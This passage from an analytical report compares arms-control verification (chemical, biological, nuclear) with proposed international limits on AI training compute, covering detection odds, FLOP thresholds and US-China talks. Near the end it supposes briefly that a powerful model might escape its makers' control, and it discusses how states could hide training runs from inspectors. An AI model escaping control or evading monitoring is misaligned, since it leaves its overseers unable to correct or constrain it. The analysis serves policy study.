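The main explanations seem to be the fear that an inspection would find nothing and the availability of less confrontational tools. If so, a right to inspect anywhere is of little use without good information about where to look.

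### The weapons that inspectors did see destroyed

States declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and destroyed all of them under international verification. This is the best reply to critics who might conclude from Syria and Salisbury that chemical inspections are mostly for show. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2023) records that the states finished in July 2023, and *In the Post Destruction Era, a Continuous Need for the OPCW* (Arias, 2024) notes that the work took 26 years.

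Inspectors don't deserve all the credit for the destruction of declared chemical weapons. Russia and the United States held more than nine-tenths of the declared total, and both might have destroyed much of it anyway, since old chemical weapons are dangerous and expensive to keep. But without inspectors, each would have had to rely on the other's word or its own spies. Independent confirmation is valuable to a state that is willing to disarm but worried about being the only one.

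Syria is also weaker evidence for the critic's view than it first seems. Inspectors did not find everything, but the declared chemicals left the country during a civil war. Without the Convention, Assad's forces could have kept those chemicals as well as the hidden bombs.

The 2023 milestone covered only declared stockpiles, and Syria's undeclared munitions were still in storage when the OPCW celebrated it. It also excluded weapons that Japan abandoned in China. By January 2026, Japan had destroyed 149,378 of the 174,417 declared items, about 86 percent.

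The criticism is also aimed at the wrong part of the system, since a routine visit to a British pesticide plant could not have uncovered a rocket store in Syria. The critic has a stronger case against challenge inspections, whose value is unproven because no government has used them in nearly 30 years.

### How much a clean record proves

A clean inspection makes a violation at the inspected site less likely but doesn't rule it out. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a declared plant is diverting chemicals, and that inspectors would detect a diversion 60 percent of the time. Of 1,000 such plants, 100 would be diverting chemicals, and 40 of those would pass inspection, along with the 900 that were not. After a clean inspection, the outsider's estimate should therefore fall from 10 percent to 40 in 940, or about 4 percent.

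Suppose the outsider also sees a 10 percent chance that the country has a secret laboratory elsewhere. The clean visit barely changes that estimate, because the declared plant would probably look the same whether or not the laboratory existed. A hundred more clean visits to declared plants would add little. The 200 inspections of 2025 are therefore decent evidence that countries' declarations are correct, but poor evidence that countries declared everything.

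Inspection records can still contain signs that a declaration is incomplete. In Syria, inspectors had recorded gaps and contradictions for a decade before they saw the hidden bombs. They could find these problems because Syria had declared a large programme, with quantities and dates that had to agree with one another. If a government never mentions a small laboratory, inspectors have no such account to check.

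The record also leaves out some of the regime's successes. If a government considered a secret programme but dropped it for fear of inspectors, there would be nothing to find and nobody would have a reason to announce it. The number of discovered violations therefore cannot show whether inspections work, since a low number could mean that inspections deter cheating or that they miss it. Another way to judge what inspectors add is to compare the Convention with treaties that have stronger inspections or none.

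## Limits on nuclear and biological research, and when states accept inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, has no inspectors. It uses much the same test as the chemical treaty. Members may not develop, make, stockpile or keep germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other ...". Article I does not mention research, so scientists may study a dangerous microbe as long as they do not develop a weapon from it. The Convention does not define where research ends and development begins.

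A government that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Members also promise to exchange yearly reports on their defensive programmes and high-security laboratories, but nobody checks the reports and many governments don't send them.

The Soviet Union joined the Convention and then expanded a huge secret weapons programme, partly using a civilian organisation called Biopreparat as cover. Western governments learned of the programme's scale mainly from defectors, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that it had existed.

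From 1995 to 2001, negotiators worked on a protocol that would have added declarations, visits and investigations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001 and the talks collapsed. American officials argued that the inspections would miss cheats but expose defensive research and companies' trade secrets. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, also blames ordinary politics, including disputes over export controls.

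But biological research was technically difficult to verify. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological agent, and a team testing a germ detector needs something dangerous to detect. In September 2001 the New York Times reported that American government scientists had built a small germ plant from commercially available equipment and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb to understand the threat. The US government considered this work defensive, but it would probably have been more worried about the same work in Russia. Even an inspector who saw everything in the building would still have had to judge what it was for.

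Limits on quantity help less in biology than in chemistry, because a laboratory can grow a large stock of bacteria from a tiny sample, whereas sarin does not multiply. AI weights are more like bacteria than sarin because they are easy to copy.

### Declaring nuclear research that uses no nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors traditionally counted uranium and plutonium, so they had little to check in a laboratory that had neither. The Additional Protocol, which the IAEA approved in 1997 as a supplement to its inspection agreements, partly fills this gap. For example, engineers might test the bearings of a centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium, by spinning it empty. If the government funds, authorises or controls this work, it must tell the IAEA where the work takes place and describe it in general terms, even though there is no uranium to count.

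The rule is weaker for private research. The government need only make "every reasonable effort" to report it, and only if it concerns enrichment, the recovery of nuclear material from used fuel or the processing of certain dangerous wastes. Basic science and medical research are exempt. Most work on designing a bomb is also exempt, because the rule covers only research on producing and handling nuclear fuel.

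Inspectors may not check these research declarations mechanically or systematically. They can ask to visit a site to resolve a question or an inconsistency, normally with 24 hours' notice, and the host can use managed access to protect its secrets. More than 140 states have accepted these terms.

The Protocol is a useful precedent for AI because it shows that governments will declare research before it involves the dangerous material. An AI company could similarly describe its research on training methods without handing over the code. But the Protocol requires only general descriptions, and if a government left out a secret project, inspectors would have to find it from publications, purchases or other clues.

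### Iran's promises about centrifuges and computer models

The 2015 agreement between Iran and six powers went further and limited research. For ten years, Iran could test only four advanced centrifuge models with uranium, and it could not build up a stock of enriched uranium from the tests. For most of that time, it had to test the machines one at a time or in small groups. The research limit protected the agreement's limits on quantity, because better centrifuges would have let Iran enrich the same amount of uranium in a smaller plant, which would be easier to hide.

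Limits on AI training face a very similar problem. Daley points out that more efficient training methods let a developer get more capability from the same computation, so a training run could stay below a legal threshold and still produce what the threshold was meant to prevent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* takes the same approach as the Iran negotiators and would restrict some research as well as large training runs. Checking the research ban would be much harder than counting centrifuges, and would rely on interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods.

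Section T of the Iran nuclear agreement shows how hard it is to verify limits on weapons research. Iran promised not to design or use computer models that simulate a nuclear explosion, and accepted restrictions on specialised detonators and high-speed cameras. The promise about computer models may be the closest arms control has come to banning a computation. In 2017 Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, told Reuters that his agency had limited tools for checking this section, because Iran had not promised declarations or access for it as it had for other parts of the agreement. Russia argued that the agency had no mandate to check it. Nikki Haley, the American ambassador to the UN, replied that without inspections the deal was an empty promise.

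Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) gives a general reason for such disputes. Plants that produce fissile material, the explosive core of a bomb, are large, slow and few in number. Turning that material into a weapon is quick, small-scale work that a state can disguise as testing ordinary explosives at any military base. Inspectors checking a ban on weapon design therefore need to enter the places a government most wants to keep closed.

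The United States left the agreement in May 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to its main limits. Iran began to exceed those limits the following year. Inspectors had not missed a breach, but good inspections could not preserve the agreement once one side no longer wanted it.

### What the nuclear test ban leaves free

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans nuclear explosions and little else. Weapons laboratories may still run computer simulations, study fusion with lasers and blow up small amounts of plutonium with ordinary explosives, as long as no self-sustaining chain reaction starts. Negotiators set the limit at an event that outsiders can often detect from far away. The treaty's monitoring network, planned to have 337 facilities, detects tremors and sound waves and samples the air for radioactive traces.

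An earlier attempt to ban all nuclear tests failed partly over inspections, which were needed because instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. As Daley recounts, in 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Neither number was based on the science. The two sides settled for a treaty that still allowed underground tests.

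The 1996 treaty provides for inspections, but at least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council must vote for each one. Under the chemical weapons treaty, an inspection goes ahead unless that treaty's own council stops it. Nobody has used the 1996 treaty's inspection procedure, because the treaty is not in force. China and the United States are among the states that have signed it but not ratified it.

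A similar AI treaty would ban very large training runs and allow small experiments. That would be easier to check than a ban on research, but researchers would keep learning. Countries with nuclear weapons have maintained them for decades without test explosions, using simulations and old test data. AI companies might also find ways to improve their models without very large training runs, the only activity that outsiders can see.

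### What the Uppsala data show

A few famous treaties could give a misleading picture. A Uppsala University post by Andersson Sundén and colleagues covers a larger set, examining 99 ways of checking compliance in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015.

In treaties between two states, the parties inspect each other 95 percent of the time. For thirteen years, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched the trucks leave, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Treaties with more members use inspectors from an institution 47.4 percent of the time, compared with 4.9 percent for two-party treaties. An institution spares hundreds of states from inspecting one another, and an accused state can less easily dismiss the institution's reports as enemy propaganda.

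Institutional inspectors also use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. But all ten clauses that protect spy satellites and similar national methods from interference come from two-party treaties, as do all seven bans on concealment. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that an AI treaty should combine the two approaches, with continuous monitoring and inspections that an anomaly in the data could trigger automatically, so that no government would have to make an accusation first.

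The percentages describe what negotiators chose, not whether it worked. The data also cover only compliance mechanisms that made it into a treaty, which excludes failed proposals such as the biological protocol. Some of the percentages represent only a few mechanisms. There are 99 in all, so 4.9 percent can represent at most four.

AI would also bring problems that these treaties did not have. The researchers estimate that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior AI engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An AI inspectorate would have to compete for staff with the companies it inspects. It would also have to revise its procedures constantly, because AI changes much faster than chemical weapons do.

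### When proof of compliance exposes secrets

Coe and Vaynman argue that rival states rarely agree to limit arms because letting the other side verify compliance would reveal too much. Two rivals could often reach the same balance of power at lower cost by agreeing to limits instead of racing. Fear of cheating doesn't fully explain why they rarely do so, since a state could dispel that fear by allowing inspections.

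In one model of arms control, a state that might arm makes a deal with a rival that monitors it. Monitoring has to be good enough that cheating would probably be caught, which sets a minimum level of openness. But inspectors may also learn where the air defences are weak or who might join a coup. Above some maximum level of openness, the rival would gain more by exploiting this knowledge than by keeping the deal. The two sides can find a level of openness that suits both if the minimum is below the maximum, but otherwise no inspection plan will work.

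Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Outsiders took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded. Between the world wars, Britain likewise resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period limited large warships, which spies could count without inspectors.

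Coe and Vaynman also looked at Cold War negotiations. The arms races they studied account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This is good evidence that the problem is common, but it is less useful for predicting a particular deal, because nobody can measure the two levels of openness in advance.

### How distinguishable and how widespread a technology is

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) try to predict which technologies cause this problem. They ask how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian work, and how thoroughly a technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors need to look more closely when the two kinds of work look alike, and a close look reveals more secrets unrelated to the treaty when the technology is widely integrated.

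They applied this to 24 military technologies, some in more than one period. The prospects were worst for technologies that were both hard to distinguish and widespread, such as drones and cyber weapons. Of the five in this group, only biotechnology had produced an arms control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention.

The military and civilian uses of a technology can also become easier to tell apart over time. In 1964, the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze because their military missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, the missiles sat in underground silos and the space rockets had become larger and visibly different. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed to limits.

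| Field | Can outsiders tell weapons work from civilian work? | How widespread is it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | With difficulty | Rare in armed forces, common in industry | Inspections, with protection for trade secrets |
| Biology since 1953 | With difficulty | Common, though the weapons themselves are specialised | A ban without inspectors |
| Production of nuclear material | With difficulty | Confined to a few military and civilian uses | Intrusive inspections |
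| AI training | Disputed | Increasingly common in both | No treaty yet |

The theory works best for nuclear material, because an inspector at a reactor learns a lot about reactors but almost nothing about the country's tanks. In 1967, West Germany worried that Soviet-bloc inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but it also saw that inspections could convince Moscow that West Germany wasn't building a bomb.

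The difference between chemistry and biology is harder to explain. Vaynman and Volpe say that in both fields the weapons belong to specialised military units while civilian industry is widespread, yet they rate chemistry as manageable and modern biology as almost hopeless. The political disputes of 2001, or the fact that germs are small and can multiply, may explain as much of the difference as integration does.

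For AI, they predict "insurmountable challenges" to international control. They expect military and civilian systems to look alike, with any sign of their purpose deep in the code, and governments to refuse to let a rival read the code of software they use everywhere. Daley disagrees in part, and places the computing power behind advanced AI "uneasily between the cases". A training cluster is much easier to find than a fermenter, but the same cluster may serve a chatbot company one day and an intelligence agency the next.

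Vaynman and Volpe are partly discussing a different problem from Daley. They consider limits on military AI, and they deliberately left components such as microprocessors out of their data. Daley considers a rule that large training runs must be declared, whatever their purpose. Inspectors then wouldn't need to decide whether a run was military, which removes much of the first difficulty. The second remains, because chip records could show how fast a country can mobilise its computing power and which sites support its security agencies.

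Governments could reduce this second problem by keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, as Harack, Trager and colleagues recommend in *Verification for International AI Governance*. If military work moved to separate buildings, inspectors could visit the commercial ones at less risk, though someone would then have to check that no large training runs were happening in the military ones.

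### How likely detection must be

Inspectors don't have to catch every violation to deter cheating. They need to make it a bad bet. Let *p* be the chance of detecting a violation in time, *L* what the cheat loses if caught, and *G* what the cheat gains if not. Cheating doesn't pay on average if

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*G*.

Moving the terms in *p* to one side gives *p*(*L* + *G*) > *G*, or *p* > *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the gain is nine times the loss, the chance of detection must be above 90 percent.

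| Gain compared with loss | Detection must exceed |
|---|---|
| One quarter | 20% |
| Equal | 50% |
| Three times | 75% |
| Nine times | 90% |
| 99 times | 99% |

A company with annual turnover of $20 billion could be fined at most $600 million under the EU's 3 percent rule. If it expected to earn $5.4 billion from a hidden training run, it would be in the fourth row of the table. Raising the fine would help as much as better detection. So would other losses, such as customers leaving or a regulator taking the company's models off the market.

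The condition depends heavily on the words "in time". *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a paper about false reports in supply chains, uses the same inequality and points out that it assumes detection cancels the gain. If the cheat keeps the gain even when caught, deterrence requires *pL* > *G*. No inspector can achieve that when the gain is larger than the loss, because *p* cannot exceed 1. An illegal stock of sarin can be destroyed after inspectors find it, but a government that has trained a powerful model and copied the weights may keep its advantage. Inspectors would therefore have to detect the training run before it finished.

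*Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that an inspection system is roughly as good as its weakest part, because a rational cheat will use the route with the lowest chance of detection. If inspectors would catch 95 percent of false statements about declared data centres but only 20 percent of secret data centres, the chance of detection, *p*, is closer to 20 percent. This estimate ignores the practical drawbacks of the route that is harder to detect, such as having to build a secret data centre.

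*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how the value of a deal changes over time. The leading country and a follower six months behind both pause their most advanced AI work, but their stocks of chips keep growing. At first, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. After two years of pause it would need less than six, so the leader would have less time to respond. In Gan's main example, both countries would find the deal worthwhile for almost 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this to nearly 32 months, but if the cost doubled, the deal would never be worthwhile for both.

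These figures depend on assumed values for what each country would gain and lose, so the exact months aren't very reliable, though the direction seems sound. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause from 2035. Judging by Gan's model, such a plan would need to slow the growth in chips or keep improving inspections.

### Whether states and companies would let inspectors in

A company is easier to inspect than a state because its own government can order it to admit inspectors. It mainly fears that its methods will reach competitors. That fear is reasonable if inspectors later go to work for a rival, but a rule that covers every competitor at least avoids putting the most open company at a disadvantage.

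Voluntary access is less promising. OpenAI admitted outside reviewers after the Hugging Face intrusion, but it controlled the terms. The White House accord will bring auditors into six companies, but Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, notes that the accord leaves audits to the companies' boards and gives no public authority the right to receive the reports. Even perfect compliance would therefore do little to reassure the Chinese government.

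Whether a state accepts inspectors depends a lot on whether it is ahead. A country that is behind gains from learning what the leader is doing, while the leader gives up secrets and gets less in return. If the leader expects a small lead to become permanent, it has little reason to accept inspections. Daley thinks a warning system, in which rivals declare large training runs but may still carry them out, is most plausible when neither side is sure that being first will bring lasting control.

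Better technology may not remove the fear that inspections will expose secrets. Even records that show only how many chips were in use could reveal a laboratory's schedule if an AI system compared them with satellite images and job advertisements. Daley describes a vicious cycle in which a government that fears spying shares less, its rival becomes less certain and asks for more, and the request confirms the original fear. Technical methods that prove compliance without revealing anything else could slow this cycle, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the hardware a treaty would need most is also the least developed.

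Declarations and limited visits to commercial data centres seem achievable between rivals that both want them, but free access to any site that might contain AI chips does not, at least while armies and intelligence agencies also use those sites.

### The argument over an AI treaty

Supporters argue that a race could end badly for everyone, including the winner. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites many experts who put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 percent, and argues that no government would accept such a risk from a nuclear plant. It estimates that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so it calls for both countries to join the agreement.

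*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that verification would also reduce the value of cheating by making it harder for a cheater to build a large lead. Talks can begin before the technology is ready. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data centre computations today but could after five years of serious effort, even if developers learn to spread training across many small sites.

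Sceptics reply that the two governments want different things. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because China and Russia want to overturn the existing order while the United States wants to preserve it. The essay is about arms control in general, and its argument would also rule out the missile limits that the Soviet Union accepted despite its own discontent with the existing order. The more serious objection is that a country which secretly built a decisive AI system might become too powerful to punish, in which case no treaty could raise *L* for its government.

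The proposal's supporters admit that it would give up useful technology and America's lead, risk leaking secrets and create openings for authoritarian governments. Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of what they build. Outsiders can see the effects of a cyberattack without reading any code, but they can respond only after the damage is done.

Much of the disagreement is about *G*. If a powerful model would escape its makers' control, winning the race would bring no benefit and even a modest inspection system might deter cheating, but if it would bring lasting dominance, almost no inspection system is good enough. Inspectors have to deter the leader who expects dominance, whatever everyone else thinks. Evidence about the risks is therefore nearly as important to a treaty as the inspections are.

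### Where diplomacy stands

China and the United States are discussing AI but not inspectors. Presidents Trump and Xi ended a two-day summit in Washington in September 2026 without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The two countries did agree to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). In November, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) described a new dialogue in which they would also share testing methods.

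The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But in the same interview he called America's technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and the Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to chips that week.

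Neither government has explained how the military understanding will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*), and compliance would be very hard to check. Harack and colleagues rate detailed rules for AI weapons as the least verifiable kind of agreement they studied, and expect only limited improvement after five years of work. The two leaders have reached no understanding on data centres, where inspectors could do more.

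Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where tariffs are the main unfinished business. Technical work on verification could start without the two leaders. Scientists from rival countries spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the nuclear test ban's monitoring system. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses how the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust. Daley warns that there isn't time to spend another twenty years on such work for AI, and he wants agencies, laboratories and chip makers to begin joint or parallel tests before negotiating positions harden.

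## Whether computing power can play the part of chemical quantity

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets its limits in grams and tonnes, and almost every proposed limit on AI training is in FLOP. Mass is a good measure for chemicals because harm grows with it, since twice as much sarin fills twice as many shells, and because research needs far less than an army does. A team working on an antidote needs a few grams, whereas Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The Convention can therefore exempt medical laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year without helping any army, although a murderer needs much less than that, as the Novichok attacks showed.

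Limits on training FLOP could work like limits on chemical quantity if models became more dangerous as their training runs grew, and if useful research needed much less computation than a dangerous model. Both seem roughly true at any given moment. But AI research keeps reducing the computation that a given capability requires, whereas research on antidotes doesn't reduce the amount of sarin needed to kill someone.

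### Counting the computation in a training run

Engineers estimate the computation in a pretraining run with a short formula:

*C* = 6*ND*

*N* is the number of parameters (the model's weights), and *D* is the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

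Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates that its training took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

This is almost four times the EU's threshold for systemic risk but less than half of California's. Meta chose both numbers before it started, so it could have declared the total in advance. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, *N* includes only the parameters in use.

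The computing power used in reinforcement learning is harder to count, because the model writes many attempts at a task and may learn from only some of them. A rule has to specify whether the computing power used to write the attempts counts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, including reinforcement learning. It also stops developers from lowering their count by using less precise arithmetic.

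Outsiders have much less information when a developer publishes neither *N* nor *D*. Epoch AI then often estimates the computation from the model's test scores. When it tried this on models whose computation it already knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and its estimate for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. Its list, which runs to about mid-2025, has 33 public models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that are probably below that threshold but might not be.

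The exercise is decent evidence that more computation goes with higher scores. But Epoch AI had to leave out less efficient models to get estimates this close, and test scores don't measure danger.

### From chips to days

A limit on computation is also a limit on chips and time. Suppose each Nvidia H100, a chip common in AI data centres, does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. That is about 40 percent of its top speed in 16-bit arithmetic, a common level of precision. Dividing the number of operations in a training run by the combined speed of the chips gives these times.

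| FLOP | 16 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s | 1.5 million H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 18 days | 7 hours | 4 minutes | 17 seconds |
| 10²³ | 6 months | 3 days | 42 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 10²⁴ | 5 years | 29 days | 7 hours | 28 minutes |
| 10²⁵ | 50 years | 9.5 months | 3 days | 5 hours |
| 10²⁶ | 500 years | 8 years | 29 days | 2 days |
| 10²⁷ | 5,000 years | 79 years | 9.5 months | 19 days |

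The MIRI draft would leave chips unmonitored in groups of up to sixteen H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft assumes faster, less precise arithmetic and busier chips, so its training times are shorter, about a week for 10²² FLOP and two years for 10²⁴. Two years is still a long time to keep an illegal training run going. The Convention's limits on reaction vessels work similarly, because a chemist with small vessels needs a long time to make a large stock.

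The last column shows the other extreme, the largest known data centre, which has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026). No real training run would use all of that power this efficiently, but one that came close could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in less time than the three-hour briefing that can open a chemical inspection. The hardware at such a site is too powerful to limit a training run the way small vessels limit chemical production, so a limit on each run depends on a continuous record of what the chips are doing.

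### How the thresholds compare with the chemical tiers

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds that four specify amounts of computation. These are the MIRI draft; *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which mentions 10²⁵ FLOP as a possible initial ceiling; *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues); and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre). The table lists these four alongside the laws.

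| FLOP | Source | Effect above this level | Nearest chemical rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | MIRI draft | Inspectors must approve and may monitor | Approved Schedule 1 sites, from 100 g a year |
| 10²³ | EU guidelines | Model may count as general-purpose | Threshold for unlisted organic chemicals |
| 10²³, post-training only | MIRI draft | Ban | None |
| 10²⁴ | MIRI draft | Ban | One-tonne national ceiling |
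| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | Notification and safety duties | Declarations for Schedules 2 and 3 |
| 10²⁵ | *A Narrow Path*; *Keep the Future Human* | Licence | Approved Schedule 1 sites |
| 10²⁵ | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Possible ban | One-tonne national ceiling |
| 10²⁶ | California and New York; US order of 2023 (revoked) | Safety or reporting duties | Declarations for Schedules 2 and 3 |
| 10²⁷ | *A Narrow Path*; *Keep the Future Human* | Ban | One-tonne national ceiling |

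Like the Convention's rules for ordinary industry, the laws require information about activity above a certain amount but set no ceiling on it. Only the treaty proposals would limit large training runs the way the Convention limits nerve agent.

The counterpart of the exempt 100-gram laboratory is a team that keeps each training run below 10²² FLOP. By the formula above, it could train a model with a billion parameters on about 1.7 trillion tokens without seeking permission. According to the MIRI draft, models of that size have so far appeared harmless, and no hobbyist would exceed the threshold by accident. The chemical exemption is narrower because it depends on purpose and limits a laboratory's total output for the year. A team with 16 chips could do about 20 training runs a year just below 10²² FLOP, for any purpose.

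Twenty small batches of sarin add up to a large one, but twenty separate small training runs don't produce a large model. They might if each run continued where the last one stopped, so a rule has to count all the training a model has received, as the EU's does. The one-tonne ceiling has no real equivalent in the table because it limits everything a country holds, whereas the AI bans limit each training run and would allow any number of runs just below the threshold.

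The separate post-training limit is there because of models that already exist. The MIRI draft estimates that by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. A treaty could not take those weights back, but it could forbid large improvements to them. Ansari notes that fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a new task, typically takes less than 1 percent of the computation used in pretraining. One percent of the pretraining computation for Llama 3.1-405B would be 3.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is above the limit. For DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 1 percent would be 3 × 10²² FLOP, and fine-tuning of that size would need only approval.

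The proposed bans on training runs differ by a factor of 1,000, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The largest run on Epoch AI's list, for xAI's Grok-3, used about 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A ban at 10²⁷ would have allowed a run twice that size, whereas a ban at 10²⁴ would stop companies from repeating training runs they did in 2024. As a precedent for such a low limit, MIRI cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the great powers scrap dozens of large warships.

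*A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would also cap the speed of a computing cluster, at 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly the top speeds of 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. These caps are closer to the Convention's vessel limits than any limit measured in FLOP, because an inspector could check them by counting equipment.

### How fast the same capability gets cheaper

Most estimates suggest that the computation needed to train a model to a given capability falls severalfold each year, though the size of the drop varies widely between them.

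*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites three estimates of algorithmic progress, all between roughly threefold and fourfold a year. One is Dario Amodei's. Another comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which found that the price of a given level of test performance fell five- to tenfold a year. Cheaper chips and competition between sellers explained part of that drop, and better methods accounted for about threefold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher estimate. It looks at the cheapest model to reach each level of capability and finds that the computation needed halves every two months.

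Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the published estimates, which range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its best guess is about tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The table shows how different rates would affect a fixed threshold.

| Yearly fall | FLOP needed in two years for what takes 10²⁵ today | Time until what takes 10²⁴ today needs only 10²² |
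|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 years |
| 10 times | 10²³ | 2 years |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 13 months |

The last column shows how long it would take, under the MIRI draft, for a model now at the edge of the ban to become one that anybody could train without approval. This is why the draft would also restrict research into better training methods. The Convention did not have to address this problem, because 100 grams of sarin is the same quantity from one year to the next.

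The estimates differ so much because the data are poor. Developers rarely publish how much computation they use for training, and tests become too easy before they can show a long trend. Some models may also do well on popular tests without being equally good at real work. One of the statistical studies assumed that all companies had equally good methods at any given time, and its author now calls that assumption "clearly false". A critic calculated that the true rate of progress could be as low as one-ninth of the study's estimate.

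Epoch AI suspects that better data, including data written by other models, explains much of the improvement. In a technique called distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of the computation. But someone had to train the larger model first, so a regulator could reasonably add at least part of its computation to the small model's total. Rates of progress that include distillation partly measure how quickly followers can copy a leader, so they are a weaker guide to how soon a small team could do something new.

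Some savings appear only in large training runs. In one set of experiments that Epoch AI describes, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the other savings behave like this, a ban on large training runs would also block some efficiency gains, and a threshold would last longer than the table suggests. However, the researchers extrapolated from small experiments to training runs 100,000 times larger.

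*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) found that only very tight limits on computation would dramatically slow the discovery of better methods. As the comparison with chemistry requires, useful research needs much less computation than training a leading model. But this means that exempt laboratories can do some of the work that makes the threshold obsolete.

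### Capability that pretraining doesn't explain

Thresholds made more sense when nearly all of a model's ability came from one large pretraining run. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to do this, and the models then use more computation for every answer.

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of capability. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. This comparison suggests that more than half of the recent pace depends on reasoning, but it doesn't separate the effect of the extra training from that of the longer answers. Nobody outside the companies can separate the two much better, because too little data on post-training computation is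 public. Epoch AI also points to a year in which capabilities improved without much growth in training computation.

A threshold can cover the reinforcement learning part of this change by counting it towards the total, as the MIRI draft does. Computation at the time of use is harder to cover. *Beyond Training* (Ansari 2026) finds that the EU threshold and the revoked American one both ignore it. In its example, a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers at once, but perhaps only 10²⁴ in one that makes many attempts or reasons for longer. The numbers are illustrative, but a hundredfold difference would move a model from California's threshold to well below Europe's.

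*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a measure that combines the two kinds of computation:

*a* log(training computation) + *b* log(computation at the time of use)

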